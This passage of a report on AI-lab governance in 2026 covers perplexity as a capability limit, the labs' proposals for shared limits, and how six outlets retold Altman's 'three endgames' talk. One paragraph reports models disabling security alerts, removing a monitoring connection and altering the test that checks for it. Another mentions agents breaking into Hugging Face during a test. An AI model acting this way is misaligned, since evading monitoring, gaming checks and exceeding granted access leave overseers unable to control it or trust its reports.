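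Cynics said the companies were exaggerating the danger to advertise their products or keep out competitors. Alexander replied that their leaders had given the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that experts with no ties to the companies were just as worried. He cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers in which more than half saw at least a 10 percent chance of human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of control. This is good evidence that Amodei did not invent the danger for commercial reasons, but weaker evidence about the remedy, because a company that believes in a danger can still prefer rules that suit it.

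Anthropic set two deadlines for turning the idea into policy when it updated its safety roadmap on October 19. By December 15, 2026, it is to propose a policy on outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, according to Huxiu. The proposal should cover how the evaluators could get deeper access to models and internal information, and what would protect their independence. By January 15, 2027, Anthropic is to publish the framework for the pace of AI research or explain why it has decided not to.

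That last option makes the January deadline easy to meet, and neither deadline requires Anthropic to slow down. But the dates are public, so anyone can check whether a document appeared. OpenAI's one-year deadline became known through a leak and does not require a published result. Anthropic's reasoning also bears on Altman's first path. The company noted that existing rules mostly try to keep dangerous systems from reaching users, but that policymakers may one day have to manage the speed of research itself. An international agency that inspected only finished models could not do that.

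### Perplexity as a speedometer

The German writer Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* that Amodei's proposal raised the question of how to measure the pace of AI, since people have to measure it before they can limit it. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), offered an answer in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. He proposed that all developers use perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before, and base shared safety standards on it. The measure is unrelated to the search company of the same name.

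A language model assigns a probability to each token that might come next. Suppose the next three tokens in a text are ones to which the model had given probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The model's loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these numbers, and perplexity turns that average back into an ordinary number:

loss = (0.69 + 1.39 + 2.08) ÷ 3 = 1.39

perplexity = e^1.39 = 4

(Here *e* is the mathematical constant, about 2.718.) On average, this model is as uncertain as someone guessing among four equally likely tokens. A perfect model would give every correct token a probability of 1 and have a perplexity of 1, so lower perplexity is better.

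OpenAI has tracked the score privately since at least 2019, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Since GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, OpenAI has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on this code. By the time the loss had fallen to about 0.76, OpenAI's models were solving open problems in mathematics.

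If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, those losses correspond to perplexities of about 2.7 and 2.1. The typical probability for the correct token rose only from 37 percent for a chatbot to 47 percent for a system that can do original mathematics. A limit on loss would therefore have to be exact to a few hundredths, and nobody could tell from the loss alone what new capabilities a further drop of that size would bring.

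Pachocki argues that pretraining, in which a model learns to predict a huge amount of text, produces most of the model's intelligence, and that the later stages mainly harness it. If so, the score tracks the stage that matters most. It also avoids a problem with limits on compute, which become outdated as algorithms improve. A lab that finds a more efficient way to train gets a lower loss from the same chips, and the score reflects that. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a comment from a METR staff member making this point. Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several.

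The score would also be practical because loss falls quite predictably as developers add compute, data and parameters, as researchers at OpenAI and Johns Hopkins University found in 2020. A lab could therefore estimate before a run whether it would cross a limit, and an inspector could watch the loss during training and know when to stop the run.

Pachocki wrote that publishing OpenAI's scores "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this concern. Under the race model, the disclosure may also make the race less safe, because a rival that knows exactly how far behind it is can work out how much caution it would have to give up to catch up. Publishing the scores is much safer if the labs then agree on limits.

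### The limits Altman and Brockman proposed

Altman and Brockman proposed such limits on November 30, in the post that also praised commercial competition. Their first principle is that "there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". Under the second, a lab could pass each threshold only after demonstrating sufficient safeguards. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

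According to the proposal, even a perfectly aligned AI could be a problem because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Alexander's Plan C, by contrast, ends with careful labs releasing an AI they believe they have aligned. Under OpenAI's proposal, people might have to hold back even a perfectly aligned AI because they could no longer check its work.

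The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and Pachocki would not let labs cross it until their monitoring reaches a concrete milestone. This is a sensible start, but OpenAI's own record shows how hard the milestone will be to define. On October 3, Huxiu reports, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol was told not to send Slack messages while it repaired a testing process, applied the instruction to security alerts as well, and turned them off. Three days later, GPT-6 Astra removed a connection to the monitoring system and changed the test meant to check for it. A lab could appear to meet its monitoring milestone because a model had altered the test.

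As Constantin noted, the post does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs respected it, or what would happen to a lab that didn't. Without those details, the limits might never restrict anyone. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, called the post "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That is too harsh, because OpenAI has published a measure that a real limit could use, although nobody has yet set a number for it.

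### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 research on loss and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on December 4. He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to collaborate but had two serious objections, which The Rupture Brief summarizes.

The first problem is that each lab measures its models on its own code, so the numbers are not comparable. A company whose code is repetitive will get a lower loss with an equally capable model. Labs also divide text into tokens differently, which changes the average loss per token even on the same text. Governments or an independent evaluator could probably fix this by keeping a secret collection of text, testing every lab's models on it and measuring the loss per character. The labs would have to give the evaluator access to their unreleased models, so even this simple fix would require some of an inspectorate's powers.

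A common test would not resolve Kaplan's other objection, which is that perplexity covers only pretraining. A lab that reached the limit could keep making its models more capable with reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did when it trained o1 to reason at length before answering. o1 has about the same loss as the older GPT-4o, roughly 0.904, so the two would count as equally advanced under a rule based on perplexity. But on Anthropic's internal index of capability, GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5.

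The rule could also make matters worse. Kaplan warned that a limit on pretraining would push labs to do more reinforcement learning, and that this "may be a more dangerous path". Reinforcement learning can reward a model for cheating. OpenAI had some warning of this in July, when its agents broke into Hugging Face while looking for help with a test.

The objection weakens the case for perplexity as the only limit, but not as one of several. The labs could combine it with a cap on compute for reinforcement learning or with tests of finished models. Each addition would close a loophole but give them more to negotiate. Kaplan also proposed embedding evaluators in the labs, whereas neither of OpenAI's November posts provides for outside checks. His company and OpenAI both have an interest in choosing a measure that makes their own models look good or doesn't restrict their own methods. But his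 point about o1 relies on a difference between two of OpenAI's models that anyone who has used both knows about.

In an interview that *MIT Technology Review* ran on December 7, Pachocki still insisted that the labs need a "stopping point", according to The Rupture Brief.

### Whether OpenAI has chosen a path

OpenAI has published nothing since the talk that commits it to any of the three endgames. Limits agreed among the labs would not require an international agency, though an agency could adopt and enforce them, and a merged institution could apply them to itself. The November post praises competition, which counts against a merger but does not rule one out. The limits are least compatible with the path Altman called terrible, because a lab that respected them could not use recursive self-improvement to get as far ahead as it liked.

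OpenAI may even have moved away from the agency. In June, Altman and Pachocki asked for an international organization that could help slow frontier development. The two November posts don't include a government overseer. A company may reasonably look for a workable measure before deciding who should enforce it. But without an overseer, labs that agree on limits are relying on each other's word, and in the race model the follower would then gain by cheating.

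The strongest statement in the November post is that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over the future. Altman and Brockman called this a commitment that every frontier lab should make. As it stands, OpenAI would decide for itself whether control was at risk, while trying not to lose ground to Anthropic and Google.

OpenAI could accept tighter constraints without waiting for anyone else. It could commit not to train below a stated loss until its monitoring meets a published standard, and let METR or another outsider check both. It could also back a particular bill that gives officials the power to inspect it. Because either step might put OpenAI at a disadvantage in the race, taking one would be better evidence that it had made a choice than another statement of principles.

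## How the press in several countries retold the report

Only subscribers can read The Information's article, so most people who know about the three endgames probably learned of them from a retelling. At least six retellings came out between October 20 and October 27, 2026. The News International and Long published first. The next day, Huxiu published its version and the Chinese portal Sina carried Xinzhiyuan's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局* (2026). Two articles in Spanish followed. Handley's *Sam Altman reveló los tres posibles finales de la carrera* (2026) appeared in Gizmodo en Español, the Spanish edition of an American technology site, and Semana's *Sam Altman, creador de ChatGPT, describió los 3 posibles finales* (2026) appeared in Colombia three days later.

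The Information's report seems to have received very little coverage in the United States, Europe or India. The closest to American coverage was Gizmodo en Español, an offshoot of an American site. English speakers may have come across the story mainly on social media, since Xinzhiyuan reported an uproar on X.

The table compares the six versions. A detail that only one outlet mentions may still come from the original article, so an addition is not necessarily an error.

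| Outlet | Date | What the headline stressed | Main additions | Missing or blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The News International (Pakistan) | October 20 | One company dominating all rivals | Audits before release; independent verification | The one-year decision; the dig at Anthropic |
| Long on Wallstreetcn (China) | October 20 | The range from international regulation to one dominant company | A claim that Altman himself hinted at Anthropic | How many sources reported the dig |
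| Xinzhiyuan on Sina (China) | October 21 | A merger or melted GPUs | An all-hands meeting; the 2023 merger talks; Yudkowsky's disavowal | The agency, in the headline and opening |
| Huxiu (China) | October 21 | Three ways to govern superintelligence, and OpenAI's refusal to give up its advantage | A capability threshold; Yudkowsky's disavowal | The dig at Anthropic |
| Handley for Gizmodo en Español | October 24 | An ending "terrible for humanity" | A stock market listing in about a year | The names of the plans; the role of money in the third path |
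| Semana (Colombia) | October 27 | The word "terrible" | Reviews of abilities before release; controls on resources | Which path Altman called terrible, in the headline |

### One company's victory in the headlines

The Information's headline singled out the path in which one firm melts everyone else's GPUs, and half of the retellings also emphasized it. The News International put one company's dominance in its headline, and Semana opened its article with it. Handley's headline described an ending that could be terrible for humanity, though the words "for humanity" appear to be the outlet's own. Semana's headline ends with "Es terrible" ("It's terrible") but does not identify the path, so someone who read only the headline could think Altman was condemning the whole AI race.

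Xinzhiyuan was the only outlet to put the merger in its headline, which gave two outcomes: a single maker of the strongest AI remains, or somebody melts all the GPUs in the world. Xinzhiyuan opened its article by marvelling at the idea of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google becoming one company, and mentioned the agency, which Altman seemed to prefer, only later.

Xinzhiyuan also turned Altman's list into a sequence in which, if the companies refuse to merge, the race continues until it ends in the "Eliezer plan". No other account has Altman calling that path the default. Like Xinzhiyuan's version, Handley's reads like a forecast, with a subheading announcing that the terrible scenario is already showing its first signs.

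Long and Huxiu chose calmer headlines. Long's headline mentions international regulation first and one company's dominance second. Huxiu's headline pairs the three paths with Altman's insistence that OpenAI cannot voluntarily give up its competitive advantage, a point no other headline includes. No outlet made the international agency the main subject of its headline.

Three of the six articles are Chinese, and each stressed something different. One is from Pakistan and one is from Colombia, so the sample is far too small to show what people in any of these countries think of Altman's ideas.

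### From buying up compute to destroying hardware

In the fuller accounts of the "Eliezer plan", the winner uses its wealth to deprive everyone else of compute, and "melting" GPUs is a figure of speech. The News International kept this meaning, writing that the developer would use its economic power to melt GPUs and "starve rivals of hardware resources". Long also explained that the winner would do this with money.

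Xinzhiyuan explains this too, but only well into the article. It opens by describing a company that uses its earnings from self-improving AI to melt everybody's GPUs, with no sign that this is a metaphor. Handley does call the phrase an image but leaves out the money and describes a winner whose technology is so far ahead that it can make its rivals' GPUs melt, which a reader would reasonably take to mean sabotage.

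That makes the scenario seem more violent and more remote than the one Altman reportedly described. A reader who pictured sabotage would have little reason to connect the plan with ordinary purchases of compute, including OpenAI's own.

Xinzhiyuan's headline also changes whose chips melt. Altman said "everyone else's GPUs", but the headline refers to the whole world's, which would include the winner's own. This is probably just looser, more dramatic wording, but it happens to be closer to Yudkowsky's original example.

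### New powers for the agency

Long and Xinzhiyuan mention only one task for the agency, enforcing safety standards. Because their accounts agree and are so short, they are probably close to what The Information reported. The other outlets are more specific, and no two of them describe quite the same powers.

The capability threshold that Huxiu reported may come from Altman's 2023 essay. All three Chinese outlets mention the essay alongside the talk, so the original article may have too. A writer condensing the two could easily attribute powers proposed in the essay to the talk. The controls that Semana reported on the resources used to develop AI may also come from the essay, although it proposed tracking compute rather than controlling it.

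The essay does not account for the prerelease reviews that The News International and Semana mention, because it called for audits without tying them to a model's release. OpenAI had ruled out mandatory prerelease review in its September standards proposal. If Altman had asked for it a few weeks later, more than two outlets would probably have noticed the change. It seems more likely that the detail came from the American debate of 2026, which was largely about testing models before release.

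Handley's version goes furthest. In it, governments jointly set limits so that labs cannot develop certain abilities without supervision, which would give governments power over research itself. The idea is not new to Altman, since he and Pachocki had asked in June for an organization that could help slow frontier development, but no other account of this talk mentions it.

Some versions also do not clearly separate the agency from the merger. The News International calls the merged labs an "international consortium", which makes the plan sound like something governments would set up. In other summaries, the companies themselves merge, and governments that cooperate receive the models. Huxiu's opening says the companies would merge and hand their best models to an international organization to manage, though its later description matches the other accounts.

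The News International also used confusing wording. Right after describing the "Eliezer plan", it reports that Altman "favors this path". The rest of the sentence makes clear that "this path" means global oversight, and the next paragraph quotes him rejecting the third path. But anyone who stopped reading mid-sentence would think he favored the Eliezer plan.

### The dig at Anthropic and the all-hands meeting

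Xinzhiyuan cites a single source for the dig at Anthropic, while Long's article refers to "some employees." The two accounts are compatible, because one source can describe what several colleagues thought, but Long's wording makes the claim look better supported. Long's Chinese term for the source, 知情人士, can mean one informed person or several.

Long only asks in a subheading whether the plan alludes to Anthropic, but makes the stronger claim in the introduction that Altman himself hinted at the company. Long published a day before Xinzhiyuan, so the claim did not get stronger as it passed from one outlet to the other. More likely, the two condensed the same passage of the original differently.

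Only Xinzhiyuan calls the meeting an all-hands, a gathering of the whole staff. The other outlets describe an internal meeting, a briefing or remarks to employees. Their accounts don't contradict Xinzhiyuan's, and OpenAI may well have held an all-hands that week. The size of the audience affects how much to read into the remarks, because a chief executive addressing thousands of people has to expect a leak and may choose his words partly for outsiders, but might speak more freely to a small group.

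### The one-year decision and the refusal to lose ground

Long and Huxiu report Altman's remark that OpenAI must choose a path within a year, but The News International leaves it out. All three include his insistence that OpenAI cannot lose ground to its competitors. Xinzhiyuan and Handley mention neither statement when they describe the three paths.

Without the deadline, Altman seems to be speculating about the distant future, when he was reportedly describing a decision his company had to make soon. Leaving out the remark about competitors also makes him look like a detached observer of the race. Huxiu recognized that these details mattered and built much of its article around the tension between wanting a speed limit and refusing to slow down first.

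In Handley's account, the timeframe of about a year applies to OpenAI's plans to go public, which the talk also covered. The company might postpone them if recursive self-improvement came first, to keep the flexibility of staying private. None of the other five accounts is known to connect these plans with the meeting. Long and Huxiu write only that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public, and on September 30 Wallstreetcn had run a headline in which Altman said there was no timetable.

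Somebody may have confused the two deadlines, but that would not account for the explanation about flexibility, so the detail may come from The Information, in this article or another. If true, it would be one of the most interesting parts of the talk, because it would mean OpenAI considered self-improving AI within a year likely enough to plan its listing around. However, the detail comes from one outlet's unconfirmed account, which is not enough to rely on.

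Other parts of Handley's article also describe recent events imprecisely. It says the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI jointly called for a pause in September, but Amodei's essay had asked for a slower pace, not necessarily a stop. It also says OpenAI suspended training of its most advanced models for two weeks, which seems to combine the length of the company's August pause with the breadth of its September one.

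### Corrections and useful background

Huxiu and Xinzhiyuan both went back to Yudkowsky's 2022 text and told their readers that he did not advocate burning GPUs. Without that context, readers could take the name "Eliezer plan" to mean that he wants one company to win. The News International identified him only as an AI safety theorist.

Both Chinese outlets also point out that Hassabis's recent proposals stop well short of a merger. Huxiu adds that under his July plan for a standards body, companies would at first submit models voluntarily for testing up to 30 days before release. Huxiu also cautions that Anthropic's bill is only a draft.

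Handley recalls that in June 2025 Altman already described an early version of recursive self-improvement, in which researchers used AI to speed up their own discoveries. Handley also reports that on September 12, 2026, Altman said he would sacrifice even OpenAI's computing infrastructure if protecting humanity required it. By contrast, the winner in the third path keeps its own chips.

The longer Chinese versions also suggest what else the original contained. Long and Huxiu both describe Anthropic's bill, the objections of Zuckerberg and Huang, and the labs' disagreement over who should test models. Huxiu cites The Information on the bill, and The Information tagged its article with Meta and Nvidia. The article therefore apparently covered regulation at some length, and The News International replaced that material with a short passage on Trump's task force.

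Long also reports that some OpenAI employees privately doubted the company's commitment to safety after it dismissed the three safety researchers. If so, some of the staff Altman addressed already had these doubts, and readers of The News International would not have known it.
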